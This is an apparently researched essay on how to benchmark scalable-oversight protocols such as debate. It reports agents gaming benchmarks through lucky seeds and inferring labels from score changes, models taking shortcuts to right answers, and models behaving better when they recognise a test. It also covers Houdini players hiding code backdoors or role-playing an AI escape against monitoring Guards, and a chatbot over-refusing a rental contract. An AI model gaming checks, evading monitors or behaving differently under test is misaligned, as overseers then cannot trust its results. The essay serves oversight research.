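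Weakening the agent, as Wells and colleagues did by limiting its reasoning, creates mistakes for the judge to find. But an agent that can't finish its reasoning makes slips, which a critic may find more easily than the mistakes of an agent working at the limit of its ability, so debate could look better than it is. The handicap can also be uneven across tasks and models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, when Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. The same change lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score by 18 points but did not lower Gemini 4 Neon's.

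**Weakening the judge** leaves the agent's mistakes realistic, but the judge may lose the ability to use any help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics to their earlier experiments and found that debate beat consultancy only with judges above a certain level of ability. Weak judges also fail for reasons unrelated to oversight. When the team simplified the prompt for one small judge, the share of its debate verdicts that the software could read fell from over 99% to 87%. Testing judges at several levels of ability helps experimenters distinguish a judge that can't follow the debate from a protocol that doesn't work.

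**Selecting questions that a model failed** makes them look harder than they are, because some of the failures are bad luck. If an agent has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, it will fail about 100, but on a second attempt it will get about 90 of those right. *Humanity's First Exam* kept an original question if any of five models failed it at least once in four tries. A question that each model gets right 97% of the time would pass this filter 46% of the time, which helps to explain why the final scores are so high.

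Selecting questions that models appear to fail also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 3% of 1,000 right-or-wrong labels are wrong and a model is truly right 95% of the time. It will be marked wrong for about 48 real errors and about 28 right answers. If the experimenter keeps only these apparent failures, the share of wrong labels rises from 3% to 37%. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 families in their final audit because of ambiguity, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. Anyone who selects questions this way needs a similar audit, fresh attempts at the selected questions, and models that played no part in the selection. In the exam, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions.

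Measuring how much effort a high score takes doesn't require new questions. At the Seoul workshop, Noam Brown of OpenAI described a cybersecurity test on which GPT-5.5 scored 82% and its predecessor 79%. The older model had thought for longer, and plotting the scores against thinking time made the real gap clear. Two protocols that both bring a judge to 95% could likewise differ in how much the judge has to read. Measuring that difference would help in choosing a protocol, but it can't show which would work on questions that are too hard for the judge alone.

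### Contamination

A benchmark can also look saturated because models have seen the answers. When the judge has seen them, protocols look less useful than they are. Suppose a judge memorised the answers to 20% of the questions in training and gets 60% of the others right, so its accuracy is 68%. A protocol that halves its errors raises this to 84%, a gain of 16 points instead of the 20 it would show if the judge had memorised no answers.

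Contamination of the critic can have the opposite effect. A critic that has memorised the answer can reject a wrong solution without finding the mistake, and it may convince the judge on questions where it would otherwise have raised no objection. If the agent, critic and judge all come from the same model family, they may have memorised the same questions, and the two effects will be hard to separate.

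Scores above the false ceiling are a warning sign. If 4% of the labels are wrong and a judge scores 98%, it must have agreed with at least half of the wrong labels. It may have memorised them, or it may make the same mistakes as whoever wrote them. Another check is to change the details of each question, as Kelly and colleagues did, and see whether accuracy falls. They wrote their original questions from scratch, and the leading models did about equally well on the originals and the variants. A large fall in accuracy on variants of an older dataset would suggest that the models remember the published version.

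Contamination and bad labels often occur together. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Many of the problems that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions, and scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training. Keeping test questions private reduces the risk of contamination. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private benchmarks saturate less, but this is weak evidence because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Private questions also become easy once models can solve problems of that kind.

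## Which kinds of task are hard to optimise against

A task can be hard to improve on, so that scores rise slowly whatever anyone tries. It can also be hard to score well on without the ability it is supposed to test. People often confuse these properties, but a benchmark stays valid under optimisation pressure only if a high score requires the ability. Harder questions delay saturation, but they don't stop anyone from getting a high score without that ability.

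A set of problems can be very difficult without measuring ability. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) gave two small theorem-proving models 20 problems that were unprovable because of mistakes in their statements. Both models scored zero. With the statements corrected, one model solved three of the problems and the other solved two. QuALITY questions are the opposite case, because they are easy for anyone who has read the story but not for a judge who hasn't.

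### Right answers by the wrong method

Difficulty can even make it more common for models to score well without the ability being tested. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026) examined how eleven models reached their answers to science questions. It uses the term "solution hacking" for cases where a model gets the right answer but replaces the step the question is meant to test with a guess, a search or a remembered formula. One question asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope. A model got stuck on the tension, recalled that the answer was a parabola, added a two-line justification and got full marks.

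An automatic detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Among answers marked right, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a weaker model included for reference. The form of the answer may also matter. The detector flagged only 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a hard physics set, compared with 42% on the mathematics in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suspect that whole numbers are easier to guess and check than formulas.

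The detector was a panel of three models, none of which voted on its own solutions. It agreed with PhD experts' labels on 75% of 300 solutions, catching 61% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagging 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel had more misses than false alarms, but with those error rates it would flag too many solutions whenever fewer than about 30% were really shortcuts. Two models had less than 17% of their solutions flagged, so the error rates must also vary between models. A separate correction, which applied the experts' labels to an earlier detector, raised the estimates for three models in every subject (from 13% to 22% in physics, for example), so undercounting is likely for those three.

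What counts as a shortcut is also debatable. One question gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until six of them multiplied to the given number. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the multiplication proves that the answer is right, and a judge who wants to know whether it is right has no reason to object. Overseers should worry about shortcuts that leave the answer unsupported, like the remembered parabola.

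Ren and colleagues also told three models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer. With the strictest prompt, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. By the panel's count, 4.8 of the 8.2 lost points had come from shortcuts and the other 3.4 from sound solutions that the models no longer gave. In an oversight experiment that scores only final answers, a protocol could likewise raise policy accuracy by rewarding better guesses, which would not help where nobody can check a guess.

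### When the agent can run the check itself

Tasks with automatic checks give the experimenter a clear score, but the agent or the researcher can often bypass the supervisor by running the same check or an easier substitute. The supervisor is harder to bypass on tasks that need judgement, because no program computes the answer. For the same reason, any score on these tasks can be disputed.

The April 2026 search for weak-to-strong methods seems to confirm this, since the agents gamed the mathematics and coding sets, while the chat-preference set was harder to game. Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent the gaming. In the coding set, for example, they balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty so that the agents couldn't use difficulty to guess which programs were right, but the agents ran the programs instead.

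This is only one set of each kind, though, and the server scored all of them automatically, including the chat set. Two of the agents' tricks, picking lucky seeds and inferring labels from changes in the score, would work on any set of yes-or-no questions. The chat set was protected because the agents couldn't work out its labels themselves. An agent can run a program to find out whether it works, but it has no similar way to find out which of two replies a person preferred.

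The chat labels are also a less trustworthy measure of quality, because they record what raters liked. A method that reproduces a bias the raters share will get a high PGR. The ideal task has an answer that the experimenter can be sure of and the agent can't compute. Several kinds of task come close to this, because the answer is kept secret, doesn't exist yet when the question is asked, or is built into the question.

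### Secrecy and time

A private test set prevents a model from memorising the questions while they stay private. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, has an unpublished test part, a published validation part and a reserve. The rankings of 13 models on the test and validation parts were almost identical, so a new model that does much better on the published part than on the unpublished one was probably trained on it.

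A higher score on public tasks than on private ones doesn't prove that a model has memorised the public tasks. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests tool use on 500 public and 500 private tasks, found that models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public half, and it treats a gap as a reason to investigate. For a model that passes about half the tasks, chance alone could produce a gap of six points. A small gap doesn't prove that the private tasks have stayed secret either. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, watches for a narrowing gap between scores on its public and semi-private sets, because that can mean the semi-private puzzles have leaked. It also has agreements with AI companies that they won't retain the puzzles, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

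Published questions can leak on a large scale. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a benchmark question and let them keep writing after they had answered it. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then reproduced other test questions, including 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions. When leaked questions earned no credit, this model fell from first of the four to last. The penalty is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions without the leak. Grading rules can also leak when they are hidden from the agent. When asked to list its instructions for a musical harmony task, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests.

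**Questions newer than the model** don't need to be kept secret. LiveBench replaces about a sixth of its questions every month, according to *Position* (2026). *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, which takes questions from newly published mathematics papers. One monthly edition of its final-answer benchmark takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human review. Models have done about equally well on editions from before and after their release, which suggests little contamination. But the best score rose from just under 20% to 80.6% in a year, and the team has already had to look for harder questions. In an oversight experiment, the questions must be newer than the agent, the critic and the judge, and none of the three can have access to the source papers.

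One part of MathArena asks models to prove claims that a recent paper has refuted. This suits oversight benchmarks especially well because any claimed proof must be wrong, so the experimenter can grade the response without following the mathematics. A weak judge could assess the same false proofs with and without a critic. But the supply of false proofs may run short, because GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement on the August 2026 edition.

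**Forecasting** questions have answers that no model can have memorised, provided the model answers before the event. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded search results every two days for 150 open questions from prediction markets. When they repeated the searches after the events, the results all but stated the outcome for up to 92% of the questions, despite date filters. A match preview can keep its old date after someone rewrites it as a match report. To replay old questions, researchers therefore need evidence saved while the questions were open. On the saved evidence, every model was less accurate than the market, and changing the search service could affect a score more than changing the model.

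Other current results show a smaller gap between AI and human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute acknowledges that the human forecasts date from 2024, which is the main objection in *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, off-the-shelf models were approaching the crowd's forecast by May 2026 but remained well behind professionals, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

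Entrants may be able to score well on a forecasting benchmark with very little forecasting. ForecastBench shows them a recent market price for half of its questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that anyone who submitted this price unchanged would score 70.93 on those questions, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. Three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. An oversight experiment on forecasts should therefore include a judge who copies the market price.

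Even without copying, it takes many forecasts to tell judges apart. Suppose events have a 70% chance of happening, and one judge says 70% while another says 60%. The better judge's expected advantage in squared error is only 0.01, and an experiment would need about 660 such questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. Four models that forecast all 104 matches in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) were even harder to tell apart. They picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none beat the betting market.

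### Generated puzzles and formal proofs

A program can generate endless new puzzles and compute their answers, so memorising old ones is useless. But a developer can train a model on unlimited examples from the same generator, and an agent with a computer may be able to write the solver itself. New puzzles with the same rules don't reveal either problem, so changing the rules is a better test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment that altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell by 13.3 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 15.8. Some of the fall may have occurred because the altered tasks are harder, so an experimenter should also test them on people or models that have never practised the originals.

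**Formal proofs** have the cleanest check, because Lean's kernel verifies every step, so a persuasive but invalid argument gets no credit. But the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a careless translation can change the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched 13 versions of five benchmarks and found 398 defects that a computer could certify, with some counted more than once because the versions overlap. Half were in a single set that declared statements as axioms, which a prover could cite as known facts.

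The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in older versions of Lean made some unchecked proofs look accepted, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. A working checker also makes the weak judge unnecessary. To test oversight, the experimenter has to withhold the checker, and the result then depends on how well Lean proofs represent work that has no checker.

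### Opponents, planted errors and experts

In a two-sided game, a trick stops working once the opponent learns to answer it. This applies to debate and to prover-verifier games, in which a strong model must write solutions that a weaker one can check. The best evidence is the debate training by Kenton's group, in which the agent kept its accuracy while an agent without an opponent lost it. But an opponent doesn't protect against tricks that work on the judge, as the false attacks in the Wells experiment showed. The win rate doesn't measure truth either, because two copies of a model playing a symmetric game each win half the time whether they are honest or not.

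Verdicts can also leave the cause of a failure unclear. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that judges might do worse on harder questions because the debates are confusing, or because debaters have begun to gain from arguing for falsehoods. To tell these two causes apart, an experimenter has to know where the real errors are.

*FindTheFlaws* contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language, with any errors marked by experts. Some of the errors are models' own mistakes, while experts wrote others or asked models to insert them. A model has to say whether a solution is sound and, if it is flawed, identify the error that the experts marked. A critic that persuades the judge with a false calculation can get the verdict right, but it fails to identify the marked error.

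| Material | Best model's verdicts (F1) | Best model identifies the error | Human experts identify the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical solutions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science solutions | 0.80 | 69% | not measured |
| Arguments about whether a program is right | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | not applicable | 40% | 26% |

The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. The older ones can still serve as weak judges. GPT-4o, for example, did about as well as Claude Opus 4 at giving verdicts on the science solutions but was worse at identifying the errors. The last row of the table is the most relevant to debate, but the experts' 26% suggests that some of the marked errors are a matter of opinion.

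Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may also differ from those of a model that has trained against a judge. They used a Claude model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which adds another judge that could be wrong. Because the annotations are public, future models may memorise them. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) avoids the disputes over labels by inserting plausible mistakes into proofs that Lean has verified, though this works only for formal mathematics.

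**Expert judgement** is the only option for much open-ended work, such as deciding whether a research report is misleading. An agent can't check its work against an expert on demand, as it can with a test program, but it can still learn what experts overlook, and experts who share a bias will approve the same bad work. Experts are also expensive. The shortcut audit needed 21 PhD annotators to label 300 solutions once each. Replacing experts with models brings back judge hacking, and Dekoninck and colleagues note that model judges can favour their own proofs.

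### A mixed set with one part unseen

| Type of task | What it resists | What it doesn't resist |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Memorising the questions | Leaks, shortcuts, repeated submissions |
| Questions newer than the model | Memorising the questions | Shortcuts, saturation |
| Forecasts | Memorising or looking up answers | Copying the market, luck |
| Generated puzzles | Memorising particular puzzles | Writing a solver, practising on the generator |
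| Formal proofs | Persuasive but invalid proofs | Mistranslated problems, faulty software |
| Two-sided games | Tricks that an opponent can expose | Tricks that work on the judge |
| Planted errors | Right verdicts for wrong reasons | Errors unlike the planted ones, leaked annotations |
| Expert judgement | Solving the task with a program | Persuasion, shared bias |

No type of task resists every kind of optimisation, but the types have different weaknesses. Copying market prices doesn't help a method on tasks with planted errors, and running programs doesn't help on tasks with a hidden story. A benchmark that mixes several types is therefore harder to game than a larger benchmark of one type, if the experimenter reports the score for each type separately.

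One part of the benchmark should stay unseen until the protocols are final. It should contain different types of task from the rest, because the shortcuts in the April search also worked on held-out questions of the same type.

Planted errors, hidden stories and newly published problems give quick scores, so researchers can use them during development. Forecasts and expert judgement are too slow or expensive to use every day, so they suit the final test better. Nobody can tune a protocol on events that haven't happened, and paying experts to assess two or three finalists costs far less than paying them to assess every draft. An independent group should keep the final test tasks hidden, run the submitted protocols itself and release one set of scores. Those tasks can then join the development set, and new ones can replace them in the final test.

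If a protocol beats the others during development but not on the unseen part of the benchmark, it may have exploited a shortcut, or it may really help, but only with certain kinds of task. Reading the transcripts is the way to find out which, and the development score shouldn't count as evidence of general improvement until someone has read them.

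## Whether benchmark results carry over to stronger AI

Suppose that debate raises a small model's accuracy at judging programs from 70% to 80%. A developer who relies on that result to supervise an AI more capable than any person is assuming that an AI with its own reasons for lying would lie in a similar way to the agents in the experiment, which lied because a prompt told them to. The developer is also assuming that the small model's mistakes resemble a human judge's, and that debate helps on questions nobody can settle as well as on programs that can be checked with tests. Finally, the gain has to persist as agents improve, and an agent has to behave in use as it did in the experiment. If any of these assumptions is badly wrong, the benchmark result could be misleading.

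### Lying on instruction and lying by choice

An AI that chooses to lie can also choose when. Suppose a judge catches 95% of lies on 95 out of 100 questions, and none on the other five. If an experimenter assigns the lies at random, the judge will catch about 90% of them. But an agent that has learned on which five questions the judge misses lies will lie only on those, and the judge will catch nothing. Models told to lie may also do it badly, since Carro's group found that models argue less persuasively for opinions they don't hold.

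Prompting gives experimenters plenty of lies to study, whereas current models usually argue for the truth when they have a choice. It also takes few resources and works on models whose weights the experimenter can't access. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used prompts for this reason in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, although they consider training models to behave adversarially more realistic.

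Prompting a model to mislead is acceptable for a first comparison of protocols, but it is a poor basis for trusting a protocol against a model with a bad goal. In the debate training by Kenton and colleagues, the reward overrode an instruction to mislead, so the instruction was a poor substitute for a bad goal. A harder test would reward an agent for each wrong answer the judge accepts, penalise it for each one the judge catches, and let it choose which questions to lie about.

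### Model judges and human judges

Two equally accurate judges can get different questions wrong. If a person and a small model are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 4% of questions. A protocol that corrects the model's mistakes might then correct few of the person's.

Evidence is mixed on whether the same protocols help both people and models. Debate helped both in Khan's experiments with hidden stories, but in Carro's experiments it helped people and made some model judges worse.

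Kenton and colleagues used a weaker model as the judge because they expect developers to use each generation of models to oversee the training of the next. In that case, the weaker model is the actual overseer, not a substitute for a person, so it doesn't need to resemble one. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but someone still has to establish that the first overseeing model is trustworthy.

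Only the ranking of protocols has to carry over to stronger AI for a benchmark to help choose between them. An experimenter can check this by giving the same transcripts to human and model judges. If debate beats open consultancy with both kinds of judge, the choice of judge probably matters less than the choice of protocol.

### Questions with answers and questions without

Experimenters need an answer key, so they choose questions that someone has been able to settle. Lies about such questions may be unusually easy to expose, because a quick check is often enough. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that a protocol might do well only in fields where the truth is available.

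In an early experiment at OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She found and fixed several flaws in the rules until she reached one she couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could make a complicated argument containing a mistake that the honest debater couldn't find, then say that an opponent who knew of a flaw would be able to point to it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and prover-estimator debate later tried to solve the problem. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal and is now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, described the experiment in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects that amplification and other protocols could run into the same problem.

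Experiments with current models could easily fail to show the value of longer debates, because the models' debates are so short. Irving says models can manage only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy decays, whereas people can argue for hours. Easy questions may also hide the benefit. In the complexity theory behind debate, extra turns help only with harder classes of problem, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that this is why additional turns made no difference on their school maths problems.

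Forecasts and planted errors can bring a benchmark closer to the real case, because nobody taking part knows the answer when the judge decides. But they don't cover questions that stay unresolved. An experimenter could get indirect evidence about those by sorting other questions by how long an expert needs to check an answer, from one minute to several days. If debate's advantage stayed about the same across that range, expecting one where no expert can check would be more reasonable. If the advantage shrank steadily as checking took longer, results on quick questions would be a poor guide to questions no expert can check.

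### Extending a trend

No one can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but experimenters can measure how oversight changes as models improve and extend the trend. Engels and colleagues did this with four games between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and an opponent that tries to defeat oversight, which they call Houdini. Many models played each other in both roles. From the results, each model received one Elo rating as a Guard, *E*<sub>G</sub>, and another as a Houdini, *E*<sub>H</sub>. Elo ratings come from chess, and they predict the Guard's chance of winning:

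*p* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the two ratings are equal, and a 9% chance when the Houdini is rated 400 points higher. The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a measure of general ability.

They expected a rating to stay flat until a model can play the game, then rise in a straight line, and then level off once there is nothing left to learn. They confirmed this pattern with a simple game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who stops at 16 can always win, because the opponent has to stop somewhere from 17 to 20, which leaves 21 within reach. Once a model has worked out this strategy, being more intelligent doesn't help.

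| Game | What Houdini does | As general ability rises | Oversight succeeds at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers, who try to vote it out | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two debaters argue opposite sides before a judge, the Guard | The judge improves, debaters' ratings stay flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a harmful function in a working program | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
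| Wargames | Role-plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company | The Guard improves, Houdini's rating stays flat | 9.4% |

The 400 points in the last column are a gap in general ability, not in skill at the game. The percentages also account for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role, and that a Guard is rated 500 points above a Houdini with the same general ability. If the Houdini has 1,000 points more general ability, it leads by 500 in the game, and the Guard wins 5% of the time. If nested oversight divides that 1,000-point gap into five steps of 200, each Guard leads its Houdini by 300 points and wins 85% of the time. All five steps must succeed, so the overall chance of success is 0.85<sup>5</sup>,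 or 44%.

The percentages can't be used to rank the four games as methods of oversight. Debate's is far higher than the others, but a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The rising line for judges is more encouraging. It appeared on three of four question sets, and on the fourth, yes-or-no reading questions called BoolQ, performance was mostly flat. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues likewise found that in debate the advantage of arguing for the truth rose with the agent's skill.

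The forecasts depend on several assumptions:

- The lines stay straight, with no levelling off, although the researchers' own theory predicts that they will eventually level off.
- Chatbot Arena ratings measure general ability. Companies have been able to raise theirs by testing many private versions.
- A model told to sabotage or deceive behaves like one that wants to.
- The steps of nested oversight are independent. If the first Guard misses a fault in the model it approves, that model may be a worse Guard at the next step.

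The forecasts could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. If Guards reach their limit before Houdinis do, a favourable trend could reverse with no warning in the earlier data. But the forecast for Backdoor Code may be too pessimistic. In the games, even the strongest Houdinis barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards, so the figure of 10.0% seems to come from extending the lines well beyond the data. Stronger Houdinis did better because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were harder to detect. This source of improvement will run out once nearly every backdoor works.

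Irving expects a more abrupt change than a straight line would show. He told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022 that had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that more capable models should generalise better. Irving thought that might be true but wouldn't rely on it, because Claude Fable had recently refused to help with his rental contract, saying it might be a cyberattack. These are anecdotes, but the general point is sound. Nearly all the evidence comes from models that people can still supervise, and the trend matters most once they no longer can.

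### Behaviour under test

A benchmark result can also fail to carry over because the agent recognises the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed evaluations for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke misbehaviour. It discusses awareness of being evaluated together with external validity, or whether a result holds outside the test.

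Models can also do worse in evaluations than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was measuring. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

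In a small experiment presented as tentative, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. An effect in this direction would make a model look better behaved on a benchmark than it is elsewhere. The finding is compatible with the OpenAI result, because the line revealed what the test measured as well as that it was a test.

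Developers don't always publish the size of this effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, an AI judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct for the effect.

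In oversight experiments, an agent's awareness that it is being tested should matter least when a prompt tells it to defend a wrong answer, because the experiment isn't measuring the agent's own honesty. It matters more in open consultancy, where an agent that suspects its honesty is being tested may tell the truth and make the protocol look effective. Awareness could even change how protocols rank, because a debate with an opponent and a judge looks much more like an experiment than an ordinary request does. Debate might then get credit for honesty that the agent would not show elsewhere. An experimenter can estimate the effect by running each protocol with and without a line that states the objective, and by applying each protocol to a sample of real requests.

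Monitoring after release can catch failures that a benchmark misses. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. Monitoring works for failures that someone can recognise and recover from. It can't replace a valid test before release when the first failure might be irreversible, or when the overseer can't tell that anything has gone wrong.

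### What the proofs add

A proof can cover models that don't exist yet if its assumptions hold for them. In the original argument for debate, an honest debater might need an astronomical amount of computation to win. Two theorems improve on that argument.

*Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers arguments with many steps, each of which a person could judge. Suppose an AI claims that 10,000 payments all match their invoices. One debater writes out all 10,000 comparisons, the other points to one it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. As the argument gets longer, the work needed from the honest debater grows at a manageable (polynomial) rate, and the honest debater can win even against an opponent with exponentially more computation. The theorem assumes that a manageable argument of this kind exists and that people judge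 the individual steps correctly. When those judgements are uncertain, it also assumes that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in their probabilities.

The second theorem, for prover-estimator debate, addresses obfuscated arguments. It requires a similar kind of stability, and it also requires the prover to be able to defend the true claims it makes. An AI that reaches a correct answer by something like intuition might not meet this second condition, and it is unclear for how many important questions the condition holds.

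Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove that scalable oversight would work even in a simplified mathematical model of an AI with superhuman heuristics. This is consistent with the theorems, which hold only under certain conditions.

Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, combine debate with three further requirements. They argue that together these would solve outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI a reward that favours the behaviour people want. Experiments could test parts of all four:

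- **Debate.** The theory describes an equilibrium, and experimenters can check whether training gets there. Guan and Hou's small models didn't get there, and the accuracy gains in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues don't show that theirs did.
- **Exploration guarantees.** Training can reinforce only behaviour that the model tries. An experimenter could build a model that deliberately avoids certain good answers and see whether debate training still finds them.
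- **A solution to obfuscated arguments.** An experimenter could plant an error in an argument so long that neither debater can find it, and measure how often the judge accepts the conclusion.
- **Good human input.** People could judge the small claims at the end of a debate, with experts checking for errors that most of them share.

These tests can refute an assumption more reliably than they can confirm it. If judges regularly accept arguments with planted errors, the protocol has a problem that is likely to persist with stronger debaters. Even if they rarely do, a stronger debater might still write an argument that deceives them.

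### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that superhuman AI is likely to be catastrophic (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky opened by saying he expects superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

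Yudkowsky had set out his reasons at greater length in *The Problem*, written with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025). They argue that superhuman AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that we should expect human extinction if it is built with anything like today's understanding or methods. They also expect AI to pass quickly through the range of human ability. In Go, AI took about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. If general ability rises as fast, there will be little time to test oversight on models slightly better than people, which are the most informative ones to test.

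Irving agrees with much of this. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says that AI companies rely too heavily on good behaviour generalising, that their data contain no examples of superintelligence, and that AI development should slow down now. But he thinks better evidence is attainable. Companies mostly study their most advanced model. Resolution plans to add small experiments designed to reproduce an obstacle expected in stronger AI, as well as mathematical models of that AI. It hopes to show that one training method overcomes a given obstacle and another doesn't, and then to persuade companies to adopt the better one. Irving also expects AI to speed up the theoretical work, because a computer can check a proof. He doesn't claim to know which line of research will succeed, so he is pursuing several.

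Neither Irving nor Yudkowsky thinks today's benchmarks are enough. They disagree about whether research can produce enough evidence in time, and whether institutions would act on it. A successful experiment on obfuscated arguments would support Irving's view of the research, but it wouldn't resolve Yudkowsky's doubt about institutions. Irving himself gives some grounds for that doubt. He says the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and that companies racing each other would find them hard to adopt without some government pressure.
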